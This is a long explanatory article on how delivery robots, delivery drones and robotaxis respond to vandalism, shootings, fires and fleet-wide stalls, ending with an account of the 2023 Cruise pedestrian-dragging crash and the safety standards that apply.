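The highest published rate of vandalism comes from Kiwibot, a start-up that ran delivery robots on the University of California's Berkeley campus. Its chief executive, Felipe Chavez, said around 2020 that about 1,600 of its first 80,000 deliveries, or one in 50, had involved vandalism. Most of these incidents must have done much less damage than destroying a robot, because replacing a $2,500 robot each time would have cost $4 million.

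Serve's figures are lower. Kashani told Semafor in April 2026 that problems of this kind arose in "less than 1% of 100,000 trips", or fewer than 1,000 incidents. He has also said that 99.8% of the robots complete their trips. If both figures cover the same period, no more than 200 of those trips failed for any reason, and a robot may well still deliver the food after someone interferes with it. Coco called incidents infrequent. Avride said that Philadelphia had not seen "an exceptional level" of vandalism compared with other cities, but gave no number for any city.

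Outsiders have little way to check these claims. Serve's and Coco's robots traveled nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025, and the city's records show four robots flipped or pulled from the water, or about one for every 7,500 miles. If a typical trip is one or two miles long, the robots made 15,000 to 30,000 trips, and a rate of 1% would have produced 150 to 300 incidents. Either the true rate in Chicago was far below 1% or most incidents never reached the city's files. The second seems likely, because a company has little reason to report a kick that does no damage.

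Semafor reports that executives at both Serve and Coco consider the cost of vandalism too small to matter to the business. Serve has cleaners who remove graffiti at night "unless it looks cool". An Avride robot costs about $10,000. If Serve's robots cost the same, writing off 100 of its 2,000 in a year would cost $1 million, which is more than a third of Serve's 2025 revenue of $2.7 million but only about 1% of its $101.4 million loss. Vandalism may be immaterial to Serve mainly because the company spends so heavily on everything else. Serve also expects repair and servicing costs to rise as its robots age.

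The companies differ over whether to involve the police. Kashani told Semafor that Serve doesn't call them or try to identify the attacker unless the situation is dangerous. That policy evidently has exceptions or has changed, since 404 Media's *Delivery robot drives through bus stop* notes that Serve gave Los Angeles police its footage of the attempted theft in 2023. Starship reported the Sheffield graffiti to South Yorkshire Police and said that it took "this sort of criminal damage very seriously". Some owners also sue. In late 2025 Social Robotics, a company in Austin, sued the streamer IShowSpeed for damaging its "Rizzbot" during a broadcast, according to Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site.

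Serve's restraint is probably good for its image, and it spares a drunk student a criminal record for a harmless kick. It also means that police records will include only a fraction of the attacks. Police may not act even when they hear of an attack. Philadelphia's police were not investigating the two incidents of March 2026, though they said people who damage robots could face criminal mischief charges.

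### Why the robot can be sacrificed

A delivery robot under attack has no rider to rescue, so it has no good reason to push past a person. If it stays put, it risks its own hardware and the food it carries, whereas Doug Fulop's Waymo had three people inside when it stayed put. Even a slow robot can hurt someone. One woman in Philadelphia said that a delivery robot ran over her foot and scratched her leg while she waited at a junction.

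The robot can still leave if the way is clear, as Serve's did when the two men tried to put it in their truck, but it should stop trying once people are in the way. Losing a $10,000 robot is better than breaking a teenager's ankle, and the company can insure the robot or build another. False alarms also do less harm with a robot that stops than with a car that drives off. A robot that mistakes a curious child for a vandal delays a meal by a minute, but a car that makes the same mistake could kill the child.

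Sacrificing the robot can also harm people outside the company. A wheelchair user who meets the wreck has to turn back or go into the road, which is a good reason to judge operators on how fast they collect a disabled robot as well as on how gently it stopped. Kashani hopes that Serve's robots will soon pick up pharmaceuticals, and a lost delivery matters more to a customer waiting for medicine than to one waiting for dinner.

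## Attacks on drones, which cannot simply stop

Like a pavement robot, a delivery drone has no rider to protect, but it is usually in the air when an attack starts. Stopping its motors would turn an attack on property into a danger to anyone underneath. It can't wait long either, because hovering drains its battery within minutes, whereas the Waymo that five men surrounded in Los Angeles could have sat there for hours.

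### Shots at drones

In the best-known attacks on civilian drones, people used guns. In July 2015, William Merideth used a shotgun to bring down a camera drone that John David Boggs was flying over houses in Hillview, Kentucky. Merideth told WDRB that he first saw the drone about 10 feet off the ground by a neighbour's house, and decided to shoot only if it came directly over his own property. Within a minute or so it was hovering there. The Washington Times (2016) reported that he fired three times at the drone, a hobby model worth $1,500.

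*Ka-Blam! Woman Shoots Drone Near Godfather Actor’s Home* (Roberts, 2016) describes how Jennifer Youngman shot down a drone that two men were flying near Robert Duvall's property in rural Virginia. *Drone Shooting Leads to Arrest* (Crime Stoppers, 2025) describes how a resident shot down a legally operated drone with a shotgun and said he thought someone was spying on him.

A delivery drone that was shot in Florida in June 2024 fared better. Two employees of DroneUp, which flew deliveries for Walmart, were demonstrating the service in a cul-de-sac with a mock delivery. The drone had descended from about 230 feet to about 75 feet when one of them heard what sounded like a gunshot, WKMG (2024) reported from the arrest affidavit. A resident, Dennis Winn, told a deputy that he had shot at the drone with a 9 mm handgun because it had flown over his house. The bullet hit the payload system, which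 holds the cargo, and did an estimated $2,500 of damage, according to FreightWaves' *Florida man arrested on charges of shooting Walmart delivery drone*. Fortune (2024) wrote that Winn had admitted "shooting down" the drone, but the accounts based on the affidavit say that it flew back to the store.

In June 2026 another man in Florida allegedly fired a BB gun several times at a sheriff's drone that was helping to look for a bear. The drone filmed him, according to *Caught on camera* (Viviani, 2026), so the first shots evidently didn't disable it.

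Merideth and Winn both fired when the drone was low and either hovering or descending. A hobbyist can avoid flying that way over a stranger's garden, but a delivery drone has to slow down and descend, or at least hover, at every address.

Nobody seems to keep a good count of attacks on delivery drones. The drone news site DroneXL lists about a dozen American incidents in its *Drone Delivery Tracker* (2026). Most involve Amazon, and the rest involve Zipline and Wing, Alphabet's drone company. The tracker covers collisions, uncontrolled descents, parachute landings and landings away from base, so it would leave out a drone that was shot and flew home, as the one in Florida did. The companies could supply the missing numbers, but Zipline has not given DroneXL its incident count, and Amazon and Wing have not answered the site's questions.

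### From hovering to falling

A drone in trouble has up to six fallbacks: hovering, returning to base, landing at a prepared site, landing immediately, opening a parachute and cutting its power. The later ones generally need fewer working parts but give less control over where the drone comes down.

Hovering gives the software time to check its sensors or people below time to move, but it is a poor response to gunfire because it keeps the drone in one place. Some drones, such as Zipline's older P1, can't hover. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) describes the P1 as a fixed-wing aircraft that takes off from a launcher and ends its flight by catching on a wire. Away from its base, its only gentle way down is an emergency parachute.

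Returning to base is usually the best outcome if the drone can do it, because the drone gets away from the attacker and trained staff can inspect the damage. But the return flight takes a damaged aircraft over every house on the route. The DroneUp crew found the bullet hole back at the store. If the bullet had cracked a rotor mount instead, the drone might still have set off and then broken up over a road. Landing at a prepared site, such as a fenced patch of ground that the operator keeps clear, shortens the flight.

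Landing at once shortens the flight further, but it limits the drone to landing sites directly below. DroneXL reported that an Amazon drone came down on a grass strip beside a road in Baton Rouge, its propellers intact, as storms crossed the area. Amazon has not said why. During an attack, an immediate landing may let the attacker take the drone, but that is still better than dropping it on the attacker.

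The parachute is for a drone that can no longer fly safely. When Zipline's newer P2 opens its parachute, it stops its propellers and sounds an alert to warn people nearby, according to the company's written answers in DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026). Two P2s came down this way in Texas in the summer of 2026. One drifted onto a residential street in Greenville and landed about 3 feet from a parked pickup. The other landed in the southbound lanes of Highway 6 in Cypress. Neither hurt anyone, and Zipline has not said what caused either landing. Both parachutes worked, but a driver on Highway 6 could still have hit the drone or swerved into another car.

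Cutting a drone's power makes it fall, so it is reasonable only once a parachute is open, or just above the ground if the spinning blades are more dangerous than the drop.

The table shows how damage usually affects each step, though particular designs may do better or worse.

| Fallback step | Damage that removes it | Damage it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A lost rotor on a four-rotor drone; a nearly flat battery; lost navigation, unless cameras can hold the position | A lost radio link |
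| Return to base | The same, or a battery too weak for the trip | A lost radio link, if the route is stored on board |
| Land at a prepared site | The same, though a weaker battery may be enough | A lost radio link, if the drone already knows the site |
| Land at once | A lost rotor on a four-rotor drone; a dead battery | Lost navigation, with some drift; a lost radio link |
| Parachute | A torn canopy or a broken trigger; too little height, even without damage | Loss of rotors, navigation or radio; loss of the main battery, if the trigger has its own power |
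| Cut power | None | All of these |

Losing the radio link matters least because these drones largely fly themselves. Zipline says that none of its flights are piloted by joystick or send live video. Losing a rotor is much more serious. An ordinary four-rotor drone that loses one starts to spin and generally can't land normally, so it may fall straight from a hover. Extra rotors help, and Zipline's P2 has five propellers, but Zipline has not told DroneXL how many the P2 can lose before it needs the parachute.

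Zipline also says its flight-critical systems have no single point of failure and its fleet has flown more than 140 million miles since 2016 without a serious injury. This is good evidence about ordinary faults, although much of the flying was outside the United States and with the older P1. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because one shotgun blast can hit a rotor, a battery and a navigation sensor at once.

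### How hard a drone lands

Without air resistance, a drone of mass m that falls from height h reaches the ground with speed v and energy E:

v = √(2gh), E = mgh

A 10 kg drone that falls 30 metres hits the ground after about two and a half seconds at 24 m/s (54 mph), with about 2,900 joules of kinetic energy. If it comes down under a parachute at 5 m/s, it has 125 joules, less than a twentieth as much.

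These numbers can be compared with the limits in US rules. Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones of up to 55 pounds, has allowed some of them to fly over people since 2021, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Drones in one category must not cause an injury as severe as one from a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy, or about 15 joules. Another category has a limit of 25 foot-pounds, or about 34 joules, but may not fly over open-air crowds.

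The falling drone has nearly 200 times the lower figure. Even under its parachute, it has more than eight times the lower figure and nearly four times the higher one. It would have to descend at about 1.7 m/s, roughly a brisk walking pace, to meet the lower figure of 15 joules. This comparison is too harsh, however, because the rule applies to the energy that reaches the person, and a drone that crumples or glances off a shoulder transfers only part of its energy. Whether the parachute would satisfy the rule can't be determined without impact tests, but the calculation does show that it makes a fall much less dangerous, though not harmless.

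These limits don't directly govern the large delivery drones either. Fully loaded, Zipline's P2 weighs 63 pounds and Amazon's MK30 weighs 83, so both are too heavy for Part 107. Zipline flies as a certified air carrier under separate rules, Part 135. For these drones, the 15-joule figure is therefore only a way to judge how dangerous a fall would be.

The FAA is also writing a rule, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Under Part 107, most commercial drones need an individual waiver for such flights, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The proposed rule would keep drones at or below 400 feet and have them take off from sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, and Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026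 to issue the final version. The White House's regulatory office began reviewing the rule in July and was still reviewing it on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

Controlled access protects a drone at its base, but Winn fired near the delivery point. Towns can't do much about the danger from falling drones. DroneXL notes that towns may have some control over where a company puts its base but can't ban flights overhead or require drones to carry parachutes.

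### Within reach during delivery

The drones of the three companies in DroneXL's tracker hover at different heights when they deliver. Amazon's drops the package from about 13 feet. Wing's lowers it on a line from about 23 feet, and Zipline's lowers it on a line from about 300 feet. The table applies the formulas above to each drone at its full weight.

| Drone | Delivery height | Full weight | Time to fall | Energy at the ground | Parachute |
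|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 13 ft | 83 lb | 0.9 s | 1,500 J | No |
| Wing, larger model | 23 ft | 24 lb | 1.2 s | 760 J | No |
| Zipline P2 | 300 ft | 63 lb | 4.3 s | 26,000 J | Yes |

The energies are upper limits, and Zipline's is the biggest overestimate, because air resistance matters more in a long fall and the package would already be lower down on its line. Hovering low limits the energy of a fall, but it puts the drone within range of anyone with a ball or a stick and leaves a parachute almost no time to open. Hovering high keeps the drone out of reach of almost everything except a gun and gives a parachute a few seconds to help, but the drone has much further to fall.

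Scientific American reports that Zipline's engineers didn't want the aircraft near the ground because it would be noisier and less safe there. Instead, the aircraft lowers the package on a line, in a pod that steers itself with its own propellers. The aircraft stays overhead for the whole delivery, which takes about 75 seconds.

Flying low is risky for a drone even when nobody attacks it. In November 2026, an Amazon drone hit a fibre-optic cable after making a delivery in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and crashed, damaging a garage (Javed and Schwartz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). The FAA is investigating the crash (Jackson, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone slams into Michigan roof*). A thrown object that broke a rotor at that height could cause a similar crash, and the person most likely to be underneath is the thrower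 or the customer.

A line creates another danger, because somebody on the ground can pull it. An adult weighs more than twice as much as a fully loaded P2, so a drone that stayed attached could be pulled down onto the person. Zipline told DroneXL that if a customer pulls or tangles the line, the pod and the aircraft automatically detach. The customer is left with the pod and the line, the aircraft can fly away, and Zipline's local response team gets an immediate alert. The pod also has its own parachute in case something goes wrong while it is too high to land safely.

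This is a form of graceful degradation, since the drone gives up its cargo to stay in the air. The drone doesn't have to work out what is pulling or why, because it responds the same way to a thief, a curious child and a tree branch. A false alarm means one failed delivery and a trip to collect the pod. The main drawback is that a thief keeps the pod and its contents unless the response team arrives before he leaves.

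## What has to keep working after the machine is disabled

A delivery robot on its side or a drone that has landed by parachute mostly needs collecting. A robotaxi that can no longer move may still have riders inside, an attacker outside and an ambulance stuck behind it. The riders need to reach someone who can help, and to get out if the car becomes more dangerous than the street. Police and firefighters need to get into the car and clear the road. All of this usually requires some power, a network connection and a person to answer calls, even though the car doesn't have to drive.

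### Doors

Locked doors did much to protect riders such as Doug Fulop, but in a fire riders must be able to open them immediately from the inside. A car can allow both if its locks disable only the outside handles. Waymo says riders can open the doors at any time by pulling the handle twice, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

A group of riders had trouble getting out of a Waymo in Austin in April 2025. One of them, Becky Levin Navarro, said the doors unlocked only after she told the support line that she was making a video for TikTok. Waymo replied that someone in the group had pressed the "pull over" button and that they could have got out at any time. Both accounts could be honest. Requiring a second pull of the door handle probably prevents some accidental openings in traffic, but a frightened rider may give up after the first.

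Getting out can also make things worse. Gazetteer SF reported that women who got out of their Waymo in 2024 were locked out while men jumped on it. The account is third-hand, by way of a bystander and a television reporter, but it is plausible because a car that locks itself against strangers will also lock out its own riders unless it can recognise them. The riders' phones could unlock it, but an attacker standing next to them could get in too. It would be simpler for the car to warn riders aloud that they may be locked out when they first pull the handle.

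A Waymo car also will not drive itself while any door is open, according to the company's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), written for police and fire crews. This causes trouble even on ordinary trips, and Min (2026) reports that Waymo has been paying gig workers to shut doors that passengers left ajar. The rule is sensible, because a car that set off with someone halfway out could drag them along the road, but a rider who opens a door during an attack gives up any chance of being driven away. Waymo's rules tell riders to stay in the car in an emergency unless they have an "urgent need to exit". Smoke is the clearest example.

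### Voice link, horn and lights

In an undated help page, Waymo advises riders who feel threatened to call 911 from their own phones or through the app. The app's 911 button also alerts Waymo's support staff, who may then speak to the riders. Waymo warns that the car may stay still until the police arrive, and mentions an external speaker for communicating with bystanders.

The voice link has worked fairly well. KQED reported that while two men blocked Amina Green's car in 2024, its screen showed a message that she would get help shortly, and staff contacted her repeatedly during and after the encounter. Fulop and Sherman Watson also reached support, though the staff would not move their cars.

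A worse attack could cut the car's communications link. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* warns that the car may lose low-voltage power after a "safety critical event", and that its touchscreen may stop working. If the only help button is on the screen, the rider loses the button too. A physical button with its own small battery would be more robust. The rider's phone is a backup with its own power, but it may depend on the same mobile network as the car.

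Watson could not sound his car's horn. Waymo forbids riders to sit in the driver's seat or touch the steering wheel, which is reasonable because a rider who grabs the wheel could cause a crash. A horn button in the app wouldn't affect the steering, and Waymo could add one or let support staff sound the horn. The noise might anger an attacker, but late at night in the Marina District it might also have brought neighbours to their windows. False alarms would wake people up, but the company could disable the button for riders who abused it.

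Waymo's Jaguars turn on their hazard lights when they have pulled over, applied the parking brake or stood still for an extended period. The lights warn approaching drivers, who may endanger the riders more than the attacker does if the car has stopped in a fast lane.

### Fire

The Waymos that crowds burned in San Francisco and Los Angeles were electric Jaguars. Each can store about 90 kilowatt-hours of energy in hundreds of lithium-ion cells under the floor, according to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025). If something punctures or overheats one cell, chemical reactions inside it can produce heat faster than the cell can shed it. The reactions speed up roughly exponentially with temperature while cooling increases much more slowly, so past a certain point the cell can't recover on its own. This process, called thermal runaway, then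 spreads to neighbouring cells. The battery can exceed 1,000°C, and aluminium melts at about 660°C, which is why so little was left of the cars in Los Angeles.

A Waymo spokesperson told KTVU that the Chinatown fire began with a firework in the cabin. The battery sits in a sealed metal case underneath the car, so in a fire like this the seats and trim would normally burn first. The battery probably wouldn't catch fire for a little while, but smoke from the cabin could overcome riders before then.

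Smoke from a burning battery endangers everyone nearby. According to the San Francisco Fire Department's training slides, *Lithium-Ion Battery Fires*, a failing cell releases toxic gases within two or three seconds, and inhaling them is often more dangerous than the flames. The department forbids its firefighters to work close to such a fire without breathing apparatus. Fortune (2025) reported that the Los Angeles police warned the public about one of these gases, hydrogen fluoride, when Waymos burned there in June 2025. People still stood around the burning cars. Scientific American reports peak hydrogen fluoride measurements of 150 to 450 parts per million near electric-car fires, and cites an official estimate that ten minutes at 170 parts per million can kill.

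These fires are also hard to put out completely. A fire officer in Austin said one takes 30,000 to 40,000 gallons of water, at least 40 times as much as a petrol car fire. At 150 gallons a minute, one hose would need more than three hours to deliver even the lower amount. Waymo's guide says a battery fire can take up to 24 hours to extinguish and suggests crews consider letting it burn while they protect the surroundings. A witness in Chinatown said the battery seemed to reignite several times as firefighters hosed it down, according to Newsweek. The fire department's slides warn that a battery can reignite up to 21 days later, so whoever tows the wreck needs to store it away from other vehicles.

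Scientific American cites a Finnish study in which electric cars caught fire less often per mile than petrol cars, and a petrol car with a lit firework inside would burn too. But an electric robotaxi needs to keep monitoring its battery temperature, and ideally check the cabin for smoke, after it can no longer drive. If it detects overheating or smoke, the advice to stay inside with the doors locked becomes dangerous, and support staff should tell the riders to get out and well away from the car, even if the attacker is still there.

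### Getting in and moving the car

Waymo gives police and fire crews a telephone hotline, which they can also reach by scanning a code on the car's front windows. Staff can unlock the doors remotely, lower the windows and confirm that the car will stay where it is. If the battery is smoking or there is no time to call, Waymo's guide tells responders to break a window. They can then open a door, which keeps the car from driving off while they work.

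Driving it away is harder, because Waymo's staff first have to release the car from automated control, and may ask the caller to prove who they are. Until then, the gear selector, parking brake and start button don't respond. This helped stop the man who climbed into the driving seat of a Waymo in Los Angeles in 2024, but it also stops a firefighter who can't get through on the phone.

A car with a dead 12-volt battery is even harder to move, because it can't shift out of Park or release its parking brake without that battery. Waymo recommends moving its cars on a flatbed truck. In an emergency, crews may move them another way, though this will probably damage the sensors.

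Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told city supervisors in March 2026 that firefighters can't always reach Waymo, and that remote staff sometimes can't move the car even when they answer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The crew then has to move it. Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That should help with unanswered calls, but it won't free a car with a locked brake.

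Responders also need to know which company's car they are dealing with. Waymo publishes separate guides for the Jaguar and for a newer vehicle, the Ojai, and has trained more than 35,000 responders in person. Tesla has its own plan. The crew in Chinatown had trouble identifying the make of the burning car, so it could hardly have looked up the right instructions. A common procedure for all makes would be better, but attackers would soon learn it too. It should therefore allow only actions that are safe for anyone to take, such as keeping the car still. Unlocking the doors would still require the company's approval.

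### When many cars stop at once

All of this assumes that the company has someone free to help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars sat in the road waiting.

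City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Other accounts give more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the number of cars may have been lower because one car can stop several times. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

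The hotline failed as well. The emergency staff's director testified at the hearing that her staff called it 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

A simple calculation shows how little it takes to overwhelm the staff. If N cars each ask for help λ times an hour, and each request occupies a worker for s hours, then c workers can keep up only while

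N · λ · s < c

Waymo said it employed 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars, according to KQED. If all 70 were on duty and each request took a minute, they could handle one request from every car about every 43 minutes. That may be ample on a normal day. But if 1,500 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait about 21 minutes, and a rider under attack could be anywhere in the queue unless the company put urgent calls first.

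Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they would ask for fewer confirmations. This was a good fix for dark traffic lights, but dozens of Waymos got stuck for other reasons on 4 July 2026, when crowds leaving a fireworks show stopped traffic in and around San Francisco's Presidio. Many people lost mobile service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In the same article, Phil Koopman pointed out that a car without communications can't get help, and that even with communications, a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once.

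One disabled Waymo held up a line of others, which waited behind it instead of driving around it (Maxwell, 2026, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*). Several Waymos ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Barmann reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then urged the state to make Waymo "prove it before you deploy it".

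Nobody attacked the fleet on either occasion, but people can cause a pile-up on purpose. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) describes how Riley Walz got 50 people to order Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. The cars piled up, and the company disabled rides until the next morning. Hong compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which people flood a website with requests until it stops working. Nobody had to touch a car or break into a computer. The prank was fairly harmless, but the same trick during a fire or a riot could block a street that ambulances needed and tie up the staff whom a frightened rider was trying to reach.

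### What the safety standards cover

Two standards are relevant to how far companies must plan for all this, and they treat attacks differently. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its product is acceptably safe. The standard's scope, as stated on the web store of ANSI, the American standards institute, expressly includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse" and physical attacks such as damage to sensors. According to an extract on GlobalSpec, an engineering reference site, the risk analysis must also cover "malicious physical acts" and how occupants, pedestrians and other people create or reduce risk.

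Under that wording, a company that follows UL 4600 has to include the man at the window in its safety case. Threatening a rider without damaging the car fits the words about physical attacks less clearly, but it is hard to see how a company could honestly analyze malicious acts by pedestrians and omit it. The standard also describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a road vehicle works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, according to ISO's summary. But it excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse, according to GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

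Smashing a windscreen looks like abuse under this definition. Standing in front of a car is harder to classify, because the car is supposed to stop for people, and someone exploiting this may look just like someone who is lost. If the car has no good response to a pedestrian who won't move, a company could call the design inadequate, or it could call the whole attack abuse and set it aside. The first reading seems closer to the standard's purpose.

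The Swedish edition of ISO 21448, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, also excludes cybersecurity threats and most hazards from fire, smoke and toxic gas. It covers remote assistance where it can lead to safety hazards. The standard therefore applies much more clearly to the December 2025 backlog than to the Chinatown fire, although a rider would have been in far more danger in the fire.

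### What should fail first

Neither scope statement ranks the functions of a damaged car. The evidence above suggests ranking them by who gets hurt when one stops and whether anyone else could provide it. By that measure, the inside door release matters more than finishing the trip. If the release fails in a fire, nobody may be able to help in time, whereas a lost trip is an inconvenience and another car can finish it.

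| Function | When it may go | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The trip, entertainment and other comforts | First | Main battery |
| Driving | Next, preferably after the car has left traffic | Main battery, with a backup for steering, brakes and computers |
| Outside cameras | Late, because staff need to see the attacker and the road | Small separate battery |
| Voice link, location signal, horn and hazard lights | Last, and only when nobody is inside and the road is clear | Small separate battery |
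| Smoke and battery-temperature alarms | Not before the wreck is in safe storage | Small separate battery |
| Holding the car still | When a responder releases it | None to hold; a release that works without the car's power |
| Opening a door from inside | Never | None |

The separate battery could be small. A voice link, a location signal and LED hazard lights might together draw 50 watts, which over two hours uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, or about a nine-hundredth of the capacity of a Jaguar's main battery. Waymo's Jaguars already carry an isolated 12-volt battery for parts of the automated driving system. But computers and sensors use much more power than a voice link, so a battery that has to run everything may be flat when the rider needs to call. The emergency functions should have a reserve that the driving system can't draw on. Firefighters could then shut down the rest of the car, and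 the people inside could still call for help.

Fleets need a similar order, because remote staff can also handle only so many problems at once. A rider under attack or in a burning car should come first, then a car blocking an ambulance, then routine confirmations. According to SFCTA, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, but would not disclose how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would add more capacity.

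A company should stop accepting new trips first, ideally before its staff are overwhelmed. On 18 November 2026, Waymo had reduced its Bay Area fleet ahead of a storm, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but cars still got stuck on flooded streets and the company paused the service at around 11 a.m. When more storms approached five days later, it stopped all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m., as Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines*. The early shutdown left people without rides in bad weather, but it kept empty cars from blocking flooded junctions. Riots are harder to forecast than storms, but a company should still stop new trips before its cars are surrounded.

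## The case for staying put

A company that stops new trips early may still have a few riders on the road when a crowd closes in. Doug Fulop learned from Waymo's support line that the company's policy is to keep those riders' cars where they are. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, said in The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) that support agents also stay on the line and work with the police where appropriate. Riders can change their destination or tell the car to pull over, but support agents can't choose its route.

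The full rule is therefore to stay still while a person is close, keep the doors locked, record what happens, stay on the line and call the police. The case for this rule is stronger than it seems to someone inside the car, though it is easy to understand why Fulop told the New York Times that "this can't be the policy".

### Why a car should wait

A moving car can kill someone who is standing against it, while a locked cabin usually keeps that person away from the riders for at least a few minutes. Driving slowly doesn't help much, because a car's wheels can crush a leg at walking pace. Someone holding the bumper or sitting on the bonnet is especially at risk when the car sets off. A car that waits can still leave later if a gap appears, but it can't undo an injury it causes by moving.

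The car matters much less than people do, and Waymo can replace a burnt Jaguar. Even a company that cared only about money would have reason to wait. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* cites a news report that Cruise paid more than $8 million to the pedestrian its car dragged in 2023, which is many times the price of a robotaxi. This argument is decisive for an empty car, but if there are riders inside, the case for waiting depends on how well the cabin protects them.

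Engineers can also test a simple rule by putting a dummy at the bumper, the door or the wheel, in rain or darkness, and checking that the car stays still. A car that fled from dangerous people would first have to identify them, which is much harder. InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone 'Trapped' Inside a Waymo* describes a man who shook a Waymo to free someone he thought was stuck inside. He probably looked a lot like an attacker on the car's cameras.

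False alarms would greatly outnumber real attacks, because attacks are so rare. Suppose there is one attack in every 750,000 trips, the higher of the two rough rates worked out earlier, and that a car waits for somebody close by ten times a trip. That makes 7.5 million encounters for each attack. If the software mistook only one harmless person in 10,000 for an attacker, the number of false alarms for each real attack would be

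7,500,000 × 1/10,000 = 750

Most of those 750 people would step back from a moving car unharmed, but one of them might have fallen or bent down to pick up a phone. Asking a human to check each case would reduce errors but take time. Phil Koopman told Gazetteer SF that a remote worker would probably need more time to understand the situation than the rider has to react.

A predictable car is also safer for people who have to approach it. A firefighter or a parent chasing a toddler can walk up to it without worrying that it will mistake them for an attacker.

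Finally, if a car never uses force, nobody can turn that force against an innocent person. Koopman told The Washington Post that riders can't order a robotaxi to break the rules of the road, for example by driving at someone in self-defence. A reader commenting on The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asked what would happen if they could. Somebody who stole a phone and got into a robotaxi might then be able to use the car as a weapon. The obvious way to trigger such a command would be for a frightened rider to ask for it, but a liar could pretend to be frightened. A company that never builds the command doesn't have to protect it from misuse. People can still use stopped cars to block a street, as Riley Walz's prank showed, but that is usually much less dangerous than driving one into a crowd.

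### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The strongest evidence against moving a car with someone near its wheels comes from a crash that was not an attack. The account comes mainly from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California regulators.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. When it changed, both cars set off across the junction. On the far side, a woman had started to cross against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan, whose driver later fled, hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before it reached her, too late to lose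 much speed.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, put together a timeline from the investigators' documents. These are the main events after the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car's front bumper hits the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
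| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheels are turning unevenly and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Between the two stops, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the uneven wheels, it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

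The car had misjudged where the woman was. Exponent found no broken sensor or computer and no ordinary software fault. To work out which part of the car had been hit, the software relied on its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. By then the woman was so low and close that the lidars, which measure distance with lasers, detected only one raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after this kind of side impact.

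A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software didn't classify the spot as a valid place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as part of a person.

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It told NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the car would have stayed still with the updated version.

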